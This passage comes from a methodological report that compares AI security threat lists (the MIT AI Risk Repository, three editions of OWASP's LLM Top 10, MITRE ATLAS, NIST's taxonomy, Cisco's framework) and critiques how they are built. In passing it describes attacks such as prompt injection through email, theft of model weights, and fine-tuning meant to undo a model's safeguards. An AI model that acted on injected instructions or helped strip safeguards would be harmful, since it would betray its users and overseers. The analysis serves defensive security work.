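The fourth source brings a new threat but no new characteristic, so the firm might conclude that it has reached saturation. But an attacker who breaks into the supplier's server and copies the model's weights uses none of these four ways in. The firm has no category for this attack because none of its sources mentioned it.

The first condition is meant to prevent this. Nickerson and colleagues demonstrated their procedure on mobile applications, where the condition is easier to meet than it is for threats. A compiler of threats often has only the literature to sample.

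The rule against empty characteristics is also rather poorly suited to security. If the firm added "signals leaking from the hardware" because such an attack seemed possible, it would have to find an example or delete it. Empty cells are allowed, however. Nickerson and his co-authors suggest that an empty cell in their taxonomy could reveal an opportunity for a new mobile application. In a taxonomy of threats, an empty cell could suggest an attack to look for.

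### How the MIT repository found its sources

The MIT AI Risk Repository covers AI risks of every kind, from discrimination to environmental damage, and security is one part of it. The team registered its plan in April 2024 and searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers. A record had to contain a term for AI, one of the words "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search terms did not include "threat", "attack" or "vulnerability", so the search could miss security papers that used those words instead of "risk", "harm" or "hazard".

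The team had 17,288 unique records, including those from citations and experts' first suggestions. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from the reviewers' decisions and moves the most promising records to the front. They stopped after 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unread. The team then read 91 documents in full and included 43 of them.

The reviewers planned to stop screening once they had found all the key papers they already knew about, screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records, screened more than 10% of the total, and found nothing relevant in the last 50 records. They met the last three conditions while one of the four key papers was still several thousand places down the queue. Slattery and colleagues attribute this to a bug. The reviewers switched to a different model, which brought up the missing paper within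 its first two records, and continued until they had again gone 50 records without finding anything relevant.

Fifty irrelevant records in a row would be weak evidence that no relevant ones remain if the records came in random order. Even if 1% of the remaining records were relevant, this would happen about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). The evidence is stronger when a program puts the records most likely to be relevant first, but only if it ranks them well. The reviewers could tell that the first ranking had failed because they knew one of the papers it had misplaced, but they could not detect misplaced papers they had never heard of in this way.

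The keyword search supplied fewer than a third of the documents now in the repository:

| Route | Documents included |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 21 |
| References and citations of included documents | 13 |
| Experts consulted at the start | 9 |
| Later suggestions, to December 2025 | 31 (of 122) |
| Total | 74 |

Some of the last 31 documents didn't exist when the search took place, but the supplementary list dates eight of the 31 to 2023 or earlier, so the search missed those. The team accepted 22 of the 44 suggestions it received up to March 2025, but only 9 of the next 78. Perhaps suitable documents were running out, or perhaps people had begun to suggest less suitable ones.

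The inclusion rules limit the repository as much as the search does. The team excluded documents that were not in English, covered only one industry, or covered only one category of risk. It added the last exclusion after registering its plan. That rule would exclude a taxonomy that deals only with attacks, such as NIST's, regardless of its quality. This is defensible for a general map of AI risks, but it means that most of the repository's material on security comes from generalists.

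### What counts as an entry

The team extracted 1,725 entries from the 74 documents, keeping each source's own wording. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database links every risk to quotations and page numbers, so readers can check each entry against its source.

Each entry is a category or subcategory from one document, so 1,725 is not the number of different risks. One document can contribute both a "privacy risks" category and a subcategory about leaking sensitive information. Several documents can also contribute the same risk, because the team grouped similar entries under common headings without merging them. Three of the 74 documents are successive papers on language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, and the 2021 and 2022 papers each cover 13 of the repository's 24 subdomains. A risk that appears in all three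 papers counts three times, although the papers are not the work of three independent groups.

The repository is close to saturation if we count subdomains, but not if we count entries. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that nine documents brought about 600 new entries in April 2025 and nine more brought about 200 in December. New entries may never stop appearing, since every new document brings its own wording. But the 31 documents added since the first version have required only one new subdomain.

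### Revising an existing taxonomy until the entries fit

The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers choose the published taxonomy that best suits their purpose and try to file a sample of entries under it. They look for common themes among the entries that don't fit, then add, split or reword categories to fit them. They repeat this with more entries until the taxonomy can take all the relevant ones. This is quicker than building categories from nothing, but the starting taxonomy influences how the researchers see everything that follows.

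For the kinds of harm, the team started from Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models:

| Stage | Subcategories | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting taxonomy | 20 | – |
| After 100 entries | 24 | A seventh area for technical failures; new subcategories, including attacks on AI systems |
| After 100 more | 22 | Wording broadened beyond language models |
| After the remaining 577 | 23 | Misaligned goals separated from dangerous capabilities |
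| After later documents | 24 | Multi-agent risks added |

The starting taxonomy had no subcategory for attacks on AI systems, although it was among the most cited in the review and the team judged it one of the most comprehensive. A security team using it as a checklist would have considered AI-assisted hacking, which it included, but might have overlooked prompt injection. The first 100 entries were enough to reveal the omission because other compilers had included attacks on AI systems.

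The final version, the Domain Taxonomy, has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The three scopes of "AI security" fall in different domains. It puts attacks on AI systems under privacy and security, attacks carried out with AI under malicious actors and misuse, and AI that pursues its own goals under system safety and failures. Membership inference is in the description of the privacy subdomain, so a reader who checks only the subdomain for attacks on AI systems could miss it.

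A second scheme, the Causal Taxonomy, describes how a risk arises. It began as Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 list of eight pathways to dangerous AI, which combined two points in time with four causes. Three coders found "cause" too broad to apply and replaced it with "actor". A reviewer then objected that people use guns to kill, but guns are not actors, so "actor" became "entity". The finished taxonomy asks three questions:

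| Question | Answers and their share of entries |
|---|---|
| Which entity causes the risk? | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| Is the outcome intentional? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| When does it occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

A stranger's message that makes the mail assistant forward private mail would count as human, intentional and after deployment. This is the most common of the 27 possible combinations, with 18% of entries. "Other" covers risks that don't fit the other categories, as well as vague descriptions, and 8% of entries are "other" on all three questions. The taxonomy has a place for those entries, but their classification gives almost no information about how the risks arise.

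Some entries still did not fit. The team could code 1,480 of the 1,725 (86%) under the Causal Taxonomy and 1,506 (87%) under the Domain Taxonomy. Of the 245 without a causal code, 136 gave too little information and 87 did not meet the team's definition of a risk. One source had an entry called "Governance - Regulation" that never explained how regulation was a risk. Other entries were too broad, such as damage to political and economic institutions. These failures reflect problems in the sources more than in the taxonomy. The claim that the method continues until everything fits therefore applies only to entries the team judged clear and relevant enough to count.

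### How much each framework covers

Each document covers between 1 and 20 of the 24 subdomains, with an average of 8. AI welfare appears in 3% of documents, and multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, appear in 7%. Slattery and colleagues conclude that existing taxonomies are generally incomplete and may leave significant gaps in risk management.

Coverage of security is uneven too. Attacks on AI systems appear in 34% of documents, while cyberattacks and weapons made with AI appear in 60%. A company that picked one of these frameworks at random would probably find no entry on attacks against its own system.

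Low coverage can reflect a narrow scope rather than a poor list. For example, a report on multi-agent risks covers only 1 of the 24 subdomains. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, it identifies three ways that multi-agent systems can fail: the agents may not cooperate despite shared goals, may come into conflict, or may collude. Conversely, a document gets credit for a subdomain if it has one relevant entry, so a list that covers 20 subdomains may give each only a sentence. The average of 8 shows that people shouldn't rely on one arbitrarily chosen framework for everything, but it doesn't show that the typical framework misses two thirds of what it set out to cover.

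The percentages also depend on individual judgement. Domains can overlap, but the coders had to file each entry under the single most relevant one. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under misinformation or misuse. One person coded each entry and discussed it with the team where necessary. The researchers acknowledge that extracting and coding everything in duplicate would have reduced the risk of error or bias. They also haven't tested whether people outside the team would put new risks in the same categories. The repository doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks interact, which makes its 1,725 entries difficult to prioritize.

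### What every list omits

A review of lists can collect only what its sources contain, so it inherits any omission that they all share.

With independent sources this would hardly matter. Suppose that each of 74 lists had a 10% chance of naming a certain threat, regardless of what the others named. The chance that all 74 would miss it is 0.9⁷⁴, or about 1 in 2,400. But compilers read each other's work, as the 13 documents found through citations suggest. They also write at about the same time, and all but five of the documents appeared after 2020. If a threat depends on a kind of product that hardly anyone had built by then, most of the lists will lack it for the same reason. The size of the collection then gives false reassurance. (Overlap between lists can support a statistical estimate of what is missing, but that too is sensitive to this kind of dependence.)

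Multi-agent risks show how this happens. After coding 777 entries from the first 43 documents, the team considered the taxonomy complete for the risks in its database, although it had no category for multi-agent risks. The team added one in an update that, according to Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, brought the total to 65 documents. The supplementary tables now list five documents that cover these risks, all added after the first 43, though the team may not have rechecked the older entries.

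The coverage statistics have the same omissions. The 24 subdomains come from the entries, so a threat missing from all 74 documents has no subdomain of its own, and leaving it out doesn't lower any document's score.

### Adding first-hand material

Compilers can go beyond the literature by studying incidents or talking to people. Two of the nine documents that the repository added in December 2025 are based on incidents. MIT AI Risk Initiative describes one as a taxonomy of generative AI failures drawn from 499 publicly reported cases, and the other as a MITRE report on 135 incidents involving chatbots. A review of existing lists can therefore include first-hand evidence indirectly. The first document covers 15 of the 24 subdomains and the second covers 6, but neither has an entry under attacks on AI systems. This may be because successful attacks can go unnoticed or unreported, whereas a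 victim can see an offensive answer or a false statement.

Grant Thornton, an accountancy and consulting firm, and Manchester Metropolitan University compiled the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) from literature and interviews. They did two literature reviews, one of government and industry reports and one of academic papers, with a cut-off date of 10 February 2024. The researchers on each review checked the other's searches and choice of sources, so they could notice what their colleagues had missed. They also collected 23 case studies, some real attacks and some theoretical demonstrations, and interviewed two experts and five Grant Thornton clients.

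The compilers sorted vulnerabilities by four phases in the life of an AI system: design, development, deployment and maintenance. This helped them see where there was little earlier work. Of the studies they found, 22 discussed the collection and preparation of data, but only 7 investigated distribution and maintenance. They classed a weakness as an AI vulnerability if it would not exist without the AI, and as an ordinary software vulnerability otherwise. By this rule, the mail assistant's inability to tell instructions from data is an AI vulnerability, while a weak password is a software one.

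The clients interviewed worked in insurance, banking and media, and the compilers divided their organizations into two groups. Some didn't know they used AI, so they didn't know about the risks. The others recognized the risks but had no in-house experts to assess them. These findings are useful to a government that wants to know how well prepared companies are, but people who don't know that their company uses AI are unlikely to name a threat that researchers have missed.

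The compilers acknowledge that some interviewees did not know the AI lifecycle well enough to assess vulnerabilities, and that the choice of interviewees may have introduced bias. Five clients of one firm could not represent British industry. People who attack AI systems, or repair them after attacks, would probably have been better sources for finding missing threats.

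## How do experts vote a long list down to ten?

The compilers in the last section tried to keep everything their sources named. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications instead has ten entries, however many threats its contributors propose. A threat without its own entry may have lost the vote, been merged into a broader entry, or never been proposed, and readers can't tell which from the ten headings alone.

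### Forty-three threats, ten places

In 2023 Steve Wilson, the project's founder, had ChatGPT draft a list modelled on OWASP's older top ten for web applications. Nearly 500 experts then joined, over 125 of them as active contributors, according to OWASP's account of the process. They brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 distinct threats, and voted in several rounds until ten were left. Small teams examined each of the ten and opened them to public review. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates version 0.5 of the list to May 2023 and version 1.1 to October.

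OWASP's account doesn't list the other 33 threats or what happened to them. The final list covered only 10 of the 43 candidates (23%) if the voters dropped all 33, but it covered all 43 if the contributors folded every one of them into a broader entry. The actual coverage is probably somewhere in between, though the counts alone don't rule out either extreme. A table giving the fate of each candidate would show the actual coverage and let later editors reconsider any threat that was voted out only because few products were exposed to it in 2023.

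How contributors divide up the candidates can affect the result as much as what the voters believe. Suppose each of 100 voters backs one threat, and 30 of them worry most about leaks of private data. A single "data leaks" candidate gets 30 votes and easily makes the list. If contributors split it into leaks of training data and leaks of stored documents, each may get 15 votes and both could miss the list. Letting each voter back ten candidates would reduce the problem, and so would holding several rounds of voting, because contributors can merge similar candidates between rounds. However, a merged entry may no longer mention the threat that a particular reader needs to know about.

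### Three editions

Trend Micro dates the second edition, known as the 2025 edition, to November 2024. The third followed in August 2026. This table lists each entry under its latest name and gives its place in all three editions.

| Entry | What it covers | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Text that changes what the model does | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | The system reveals private data | 6 | 2 | 2 |
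| Excessive Agency | The system can do more than its job requires | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | Flawed or malicious models, data or software from others | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | Manipulated training data or models | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | Use that exhausts computing power or money | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | False output that people or programs act on | 9 | 9 | 7 |
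| Hidden Context Exposure | Users extract instructions and other text meant only for the model | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical index used to look up documents | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure Plugin Design | Unsafe add-ons that the model can call | 7 | – | – |
| Model Theft | Someone copies the model | 10 | – | – |

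Several entries changed names. Unbounded Consumption was originally Model Denial of Service, and Misinformation was Overreliance, which meant trusting a model's output too much. Whether a renamed entry counts as new is partly a matter of judgment. Strategize Your Career's *AI Security*, a newsletter for software developers, counts three new entries in the 2025 edition because it includes Misinformation. If we treat Misinformation as the successor to Overreliance, only two entries are new, and only plugins and model theft dropped off the list.

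Plugins lost their entry largely because products changed. OpenAI launched plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, just before the first list, and withdrew them a year later. Other tools replaced them, and the dangers of giving a model tools fall under Excessive Agency.

The 2023 entry on model theft covered both model extraction and theft of the weights. The 2025 edition moved extraction to Unbounded Consumption. This makes some sense, because extraction takes a great many queries and a query limit hinders it. But a query limit does nothing against an intruder who copies the weights from a server, and nobody worried about that intruder would think to look under "consumption". The change matters little to the law firm with the mail assistant, because it rents its model and never holds the weights. For the firm's supplier, though, the weights may be the most valuable thing it owns. OWASP can defend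 the decision because the list is meant for people who build applications, but a supplier who used it as a general inventory of threats would miss theft of the weights, which the 2023 edition covered.

### Checking the vote against incidents

Wilson told the security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the project began. For the 2026 edition, the project compared the vote with records of what had gone wrong. It collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers, programs that read the records and sorted them into categories. The classifiers could sort 6,639 of the records (86%), and the rest had too little detail. Wilson said this was the first time in three years the project had enough data to influence its decisions.

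The vote counted for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter. The published order seems to rule out the simplest way to combine them, a weighted average of each entry's two places. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a security vendor, voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have fallen outside the top ten on incidents alone. Its average place would then be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti also reports that the vote and the incident data fully matched on Sensitive Information Disclosure, which finished second. If it was second in both, its average is 2, and it should have finished ahead of prompt injection.

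The published order is possible if OWASP combined scores, because a score can reflect how far ahead an entry was as well as its place. Let *V* be an entry's score in the vote and *I* its score in the incident record, both between 0 and 1. The combined score is *S* = 0.75*V* + 0.25*I*. Invicti and ReversingLabs report the weights and some of the places but no individual scores, so the numbers below are invented to show how such a formula could produce the disagreements OWASP found.

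| Invented entry | Vote | Incidents | Combined, 75/25 | Combined, 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: widely feared, seldom recorded | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| B: high on both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C: moderately feared, seldom recorded | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| D: little feared, often recorded | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

With a quarter of the weight, the incidents are enough to put D above C, even though C did twice as well in the vote, but A stays first. An entry that leads another in the vote stays ahead if its lead is more than a third of its deficit in the incident record. A trails B by 0.60 in the incidents, and a third of that is 0.20, so A's 0.25 lead in the vote keeps it ahead. B would overtake A if the incidents carried only about 30% of the weight, and at equal weights A would fall to third, behind B and D.

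In this example, A resembles prompt injection and D resembles misinformation, the two entries on which OWASP's sources disagreed most. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, a difference Invicti calls the widest gap in the list. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh. The project leaders attribute this to programs now acting on what models write. A false statement that once misled a single reader can now cause a program to file a bug report or trigger a payment.

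The incidents did not cause every large move. Unbounded Consumption rose four places, further than any other entry, and Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) attributes this to practitioners' growing worry about costs. One short request can run up a large bill if the model reasons at length before it answers. Excessive Agency rose three places, supported by both the vote and the incidents. In the OWASP (2026) press release, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert opinion most clearly matches the incident record.

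### What a vote measures

The people who voted on the first list worked for AI companies, security companies, software vendors, cloud providers, hardware makers and universities. They had probably seen a wider range of systems than any single team of analysts. But they volunteered, so they weren't a random sample of the people who build or defend AI applications. Someone whose company sells protection against a threat may sincerely believe the threat is important. A small firm that lost money to a misbehaving AI assistant is less likely to have had an employee among the voters.

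Voters can also share a mistake, and adding more voters doesn't correct it. Wilson says that in 2023 prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Careful programmers can largely prevent SQL injection, and the community assumed the same of prompt injection. Wilson now says the assumption was false and prompt injection is as unavoidable as death and taxes. The voters had ranked the right threat first but misjudged how hard it would be to prevent.

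People's votes also depend on what they have recently heard about. For example, the 2023 list had a separate entry for plugins when plugins were new. This may be reasonable, since a list of current priorities should follow current products, but it makes the vote a poor way to find threats that nobody is discussing. Contributors also can't vote for a threat that nobody has written up.

A final ranking also doesn't show what experts disagreed about or how many voters were on each side. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he was sceptical of Excessive Agency's high ranking (third). He thinks AI systems need enough freedom to find and repair their own weaknesses, so restricting them could make them less secure. Others would answer that an assistant able to repair itself can also do more damage when somebody fools it.

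### What an incident count measures

OWASP counts an incident only if somebody notices it, reports it to one of the databases, and describes it well enough for a classifier to sort. Some threats are more likely than others to pass each of these steps. False statements are easier to notice than successful attacks, so some of the gap between the counts for misinformation and prompt injection could come from how visible the harm is.

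The databases also have gaps. Much public research on software flaws relies on CVE, a catalogue that gives each publicly known vulnerability a number. OSVDB's *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (2015) responded to a news story that used CVE-based data to report a three-year high in SQL injection vulnerabilities. OSVDB objected that CVE isn't guaranteed to cover every public disclosure. OSVDB had an interest in saying so because it ran a competing database, but the objection is sound. A rise in the count may mean more flaws or more thorough cataloguing. A vulnerability record also shows only that a weakness existed, not that anyone exploited it.

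The classifiers may also make errors. If they misfiled one record in ten, about 660 of the 6,639 would be in the wrong category. Even a perfect classifier would not solve the problem that Bishop and Bailey raised, because the same leak of private mail could go under Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency or Sensitive Information Disclosure, depending on how the record describes it. Victims tend to report the outcome because that is the part they see.

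OWASP attributes the shortage of prompt-injection incidents to a "defense effect". Security teams work so hard against prompt injection that few successful attacks reach the public databases. By this explanation, the low count doesn't show that the threat is small.

This explanation is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it, because on this reasoning prompt injection would rank first whether the count was high or low. The count could also be low because victims failed to notice the attacks, or because classifiers filed them under their results. Telling these explanations apart would require other data, such as the number of attempts that defences block, or the rate of successful attacks on similar systems with and without defences. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. This makes his explanation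 harder to accept, because more attacks should then succeed, unless protections outside the model are stopping them.

### Why OWASP kept the vote in charge

The project leaders explained the weights by saying that the list is a consensus product and that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn practitioners' judgment. They considered a quarter of the weight enough for the evidence to move an entry when it differed greatly from what practitioners believed.

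The first reason describes what kind of list OWASP wants to publish, and has no bearing on whether the vote is more accurate. The second is stronger. People detect and report incidents so unevenly that a ranking based on the 2026 count alone would have dropped prompt injection from the list, which few security specialists would have considered an improvement. Noise becomes less of a problem as the record grows, but uneven reporting is more persistent. If victims rarely notice a certain kind of attack, ten years of data will undercount it just as one year did.

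The 75% weight is a judgment, and the invented table shows how much the order can depend on it. OWASP could publish both scores for every entry so that readers could recalculate the order with other weights. An entry that kept roughly the same place at weights from 60% to 90% would deserve more confidence than one that moved five places.

This method uses incidents mainly to set priorities among known entries. Finding a gap means looking for incidents that fit no entry, and a set of well-described examples would help more with that than thousands of records that confirm existing categories. The 1,075 unused records aren't a set of such examples, because the classifiers set them aside for lack of detail. The accounts by Invicti, Help Net Security and ReversingLabs don't give a count of incidents that fit no entry.

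### What ten places leave out

In 2026 OWASP made room for new threats in its ten-entry list mostly by broadening existing entries. Prompt Injection now includes instructions hidden in images or audio. Data and Model Poisoning now covers attacks on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. System Prompt Leakage, which had covered the developer's standing instructions to the model, was renamed Hidden Context Exposure and now also covers documents the system has fetched and descriptions of the model's tools. The ten headings show almost none of this growth, but the document that explains them went from 46 pages to 122, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*.

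OWASP also moved some risks out of the list. The 2026 edition covers models as components of an application and leaves models that act through tools to a separate OWASP list for agents. The mail assistant falls under both, so the firm would have to read both lists. The division isn't strict, though, because Excessive Agency, now in third place, is mostly about what a model can do with its tools.

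Places on a ranked list are also relative. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth, the largest drop of any entry, while its scope grew to include programs that automatically fetch links in a model's answer. Such a program can leak private data if an attacker gets the model to put that data in the link. Invicti and Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, both attribute the drop to the entries above it becoming more urgent. They may be right, but the order could have come out the same if voters had simply become less worried about output handling. Two of the five entries that overtook it, Hidden Context Exposure and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, themselves fell by one place.

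The cut between tenth and eleventh place matters most and has the least justification. The tenth entry gets an explanation, attack scenarios and advice on prevention, while the eleventh gets no heading, even if only a few votes separated them. OWASP reports more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition in the first 48 hours, and some of those readers will use the ten headings as a checklist. Publishing the next ten candidates with a sentence on each would take little work and would show readers which threats the voters considered but ranked lower.

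Which risks make the list also depends on the scope the compilers choose. Misinformation can do harm without any attacker, as when the mail assistant gives a client the wrong court date, so a list limited to attacks would leave it out. OWASP's list covers risks more generally, so misinformation belongs there, but it takes one of the ten places, and theft of a model's weights no longer has one. The incident data may lead to more entries of this kind, because a database of AI harms records wrong answers as well as attacks.

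## What does comparing one list with another reveal?

OWASP's ten headings don't include theft of model weights, but readers who don't already know about that threat won't notice the omission until they see a list that includes it. Security teams compare lists with a crosswalk, a table that matches the entries of one list to those of another. This is an easy way to look for gaps because it requires only the two documents. Interpreting the unmatched entries is harder, because many reflect differences in scope or wording rather than gaps.

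### Matching in both directions

The analyst picks a reference list and notes its edition. For each entry, the analyst looks for an equivalent in the list being examined, reading the descriptions as well as the headings, and records an exact match, a partial match or none. The analyst then swaps the lists and repeats the comparison.

Comparing two lists in both directions matters because a broad entry in one can contain a narrow entry in the other. An entry on "leaks of private data" fully covers one on "membership inference", which covers only part of the broader entry.

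If *e* of the *n* entries in the reference list have an exact match and *p* have a partial one, coverage is between *e*/*n* and (*e* + *p*)/*n*. Reporting both figures avoids an arbitrary decision about how much a partial match should count.

For each entry without a match, three questions separate gaps from other omissions:

1. Does the entry describe a specific threat? Some entries describe a defence, or a weakness that makes every attack easier, so there is no particular threat for the other list to be missing.
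2. Does the other list's stated scope include the system under attack, the attacker and the harm? If not, the two lists differ in scope.
3. Did the compilers intend to include everything within scope? A top ten, for example, is deliberately selective.

The omission is a gap only if all three answers are yes. The analyst should use the scope that the compilers stated before anyone criticized the list, because compilers who can narrow the scope afterwards can defend almost any omission.

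### Twenty-one headings against ten

Cyber Intelligence House, a cybersecurity company, tried to "name every AI security problem" in a blog post. The idea comes from an internet joke in which a comic-book fan has to name every villain. The author says that finding an omission in someone else's list is much easier than writing a list, and invites readers to say what is missing. The post has no date or byline, only a closing link to "Mikko's personal blog page". It discusses extremists' use of generative AI, so it is unlikely to predate OWASP's first list of 2023, which already ranked prompt injection first.

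The post has 21 headings, each with a few paragraphs of explanation. Here is how they match OWASP's ten entries of 2026:

| OWASP entry | Closest heading in the post | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | – | Missing |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Inference-Time Data Extraction (training data only) | Partial |
| Excessive Agency | – | Missing |
| Supply Chain | AI Model Supply Chain Poisoning | Exact |
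| Data and Model Poisoning | Training Data Provenance Gaps; Backdoored AI Systems | Exact |
| Unbounded Consumption | – | Missing |
| Misinformation | – | Missing |
| Hidden Context Exposure | – | Missing |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | – | Missing |
| Improper Output Handling | – | Missing |

The post covers between 20% and 30% of OWASP's list. The author set out to name every AI security problem, so few of the seven omissions can be justified as out of scope. Misinformation is debatable because it doesn't require an attacker, but the other six are gaps. Three of them (Excessive Agency, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling) are strictly weaknesses rather than threats, but each implies a specific threat that the post also lacks. With Excessive Agency, for example, someone could trick the assistant into using access it never needed.

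Prompt injection is the most serious gap. The law firm could work through all 21 headings without considering what happens when a stranger's email contains instructions for the model.

Eight of the headings name something other than a threat. Poor security culture and the lack of an adversarial mindset are conditions. A well-funded adversary is a kind of attacker. A kill switch is a defence, a hidden control that lets a developer disable a stolen model. "Defense-dominance" is a goal, a world in which protecting systems is easier than attacking them. The other three are weaknesses: power stations and other vital services connected to the internet, poor records of where training data came from, and badly stored old models.

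Four of the eight still describe a specific threat in the text. Poor records, for instance, let an attacker slip in poisoned examples unnoticed, and someone other than the developer might find and use a kill switch. That leaves 17 headings to match against OWASP's list and four with nothing specific to match:

| Result | Headings |
|---|---|
| Covered by an OWASP entry (4) | Backdoored AI Systems; AI Model Supply Chain Poisoning; Inference-Time Data Extraction; Training Data Provenance Gaps |
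| Partly covered (5) | Secret Loyalty Programming; Kill-Switch Dilemmas; Insider Ideological Sabotage; Nation-State AI Espionage; Open-Source Model Weaponization |
| No clear OWASP entry (8) | Model Weight Theft; Autonomous AI Worms; Neural Implant Hacking; Critical Infrastructure Vulnerability; Air-Gap Infiltration; Hardware-Level Tampering and Side-Channel Attacks; Edge AI Physical Compromise; Model Archiving Time Bombs |
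| No specific threat to match (4) | Poor Security Culture in AI Companies; Well-Funded Adversary Capabilities; Adversarial Mindset Gaps; The Defense-Dominance Challenge |

These grades are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably change several of them. For example, insiders could fairly be graded "partly covered" or "missing". OWASP sorts mainly by what goes wrong, while some of the post's headings name who causes it, so OWASP's list has an entry for the backdoor that a disgruntled employee plants but none for the employee.

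OWASP's list covers between 4 and 9 of the 17 threats (24% to 53%), but the threats it leaves out aren't all gaps, because OWASP (2026) limits the list to the most critical risks for applications powered by large language models. Brain implants, power stations, networks isolated from the internet, and worms that use AI to break into other people's machines are outside that scope.

Weight theft, hardware tampering, devices in an attacker's possession and old models in storage are harder to classify, because they mainly concern developers who run their own models. OWASP's list used to include some of these threats. According to SC Media, the earlier version of Unbounded Consumption covered harvesting model weights through side channels, which are indirect signals that a system gives off as it works. But even if all four threats are within scope, their absence from a top ten shows only that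 they weren't among the ten chosen.

The comparison reveals six gaps in the post and none that we can be sure of in OWASP's list, partly because OWASP promised to cover less.

Many of the post's headings also overlap. Seven describe tampering with a model or its training data, and five describe ways of stealing a model. Counting headings would overstate the post's coverage. It has twice as many headings as OWASP's list has entries, but nothing on seven of those ten entries.

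### Five attacks that ATLAS lacked

Researchers at the Japan AI Safety Institute published a more careful comparison. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, describe eleven types of attack and match them to two established lists. One is NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and the other is ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. One of the eleven types, gathering information about training data, has six variants, so there are 16 attacks to match. Ten appear in both lists. The others are:

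| Attack | In NIST's taxonomy? | In ATLAS? |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference: working out a hidden detail about someone in the training data | Yes | No |
| Property inference: working out a general fact about the training data as a whole | Yes | No |
| Prompt stealing: recovering a user's prompt from what the model produced | Yes | No |
| Rowhammer: corrupting a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells | Yes | No |
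| Code injection: hiding a malicious program in a model file | No | Yes |
| Adversarial fine-tuning: further training meant to undo a model's safeguards | No | No |

NIST's taxonomy covers 14 of the 16 attacks (88%) and ATLAS covers 11 (69%). Together they cover 15, so a team that used both would miss only adversarial fine-tuning. Cyber Intelligence House's post doesn't name that attack, but it warns, under weight theft, that a thief could retrain a stolen model to remove its restrictions. A weak list can therefore include an attack that stronger ones miss.

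Whether the five omissions from ATLAS are gaps depends on what ATLAS is meant to cover. Kiribuchi and his co-authors describe it as practical, with attacks tied to scenarios from real deployments. Their own guide draws heavily on academic literature. If nobody had recorded a case of property inference outside a laboratory, MITRE could have had a good reason to leave that attack out. Kiribuchi and his co-authors present their guide as a complement to both lists and don't call either one a failure.

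The guide's tables start from its own 16 attacks, so they can't show what the guide is missing. The ATLAS table cites 22 ATLAS entries, but another review counts more than 80 techniques in ATLAS. Many of the rest may be outside the guide's scope, since it is meant to cover only major attacks specific to AI. To find out, someone would have to check each ATLAS technique against the guide.

### Full marks on every row

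Compilers of a new list have an obvious interest in showing that the old ones were inadequate. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, compare Cisco's new framework with earlier work along seven dimensions: content safety, AI security, lifecycle scope, agents and tools, multiple types of media, supply chain, and "unified integration". They answer yes, partial or no for each one. The totals are:

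| Framework | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| OWASP | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| "Industry" | 0 | 6 | 1 |

Chang and colleagues call this their own assessment and explain it in an appendix. Their framework is detailed, with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques and 25 categories of harmful content. But five of the table's seven rows correspond to principles that Cisco followed when designing the framework, so it was almost certain to score well. Rows such as "short enough to read in an hour" or "tested against incidents" would have produced a different table.

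The choice of rows also affects how the older lists compare. Suppose a "yes" is worth 1 point and a "partial" half a point. NIST's taxonomy then gets 4 of 7 points (57%), OWASP gets 2.5 (36%) and ATLAS gets 2 (29%). If we remove the rows for content safety and unified integration, the scores become 60%, 50% and 40%. OWASP gains 14 percentage points although its list hasn't changed.

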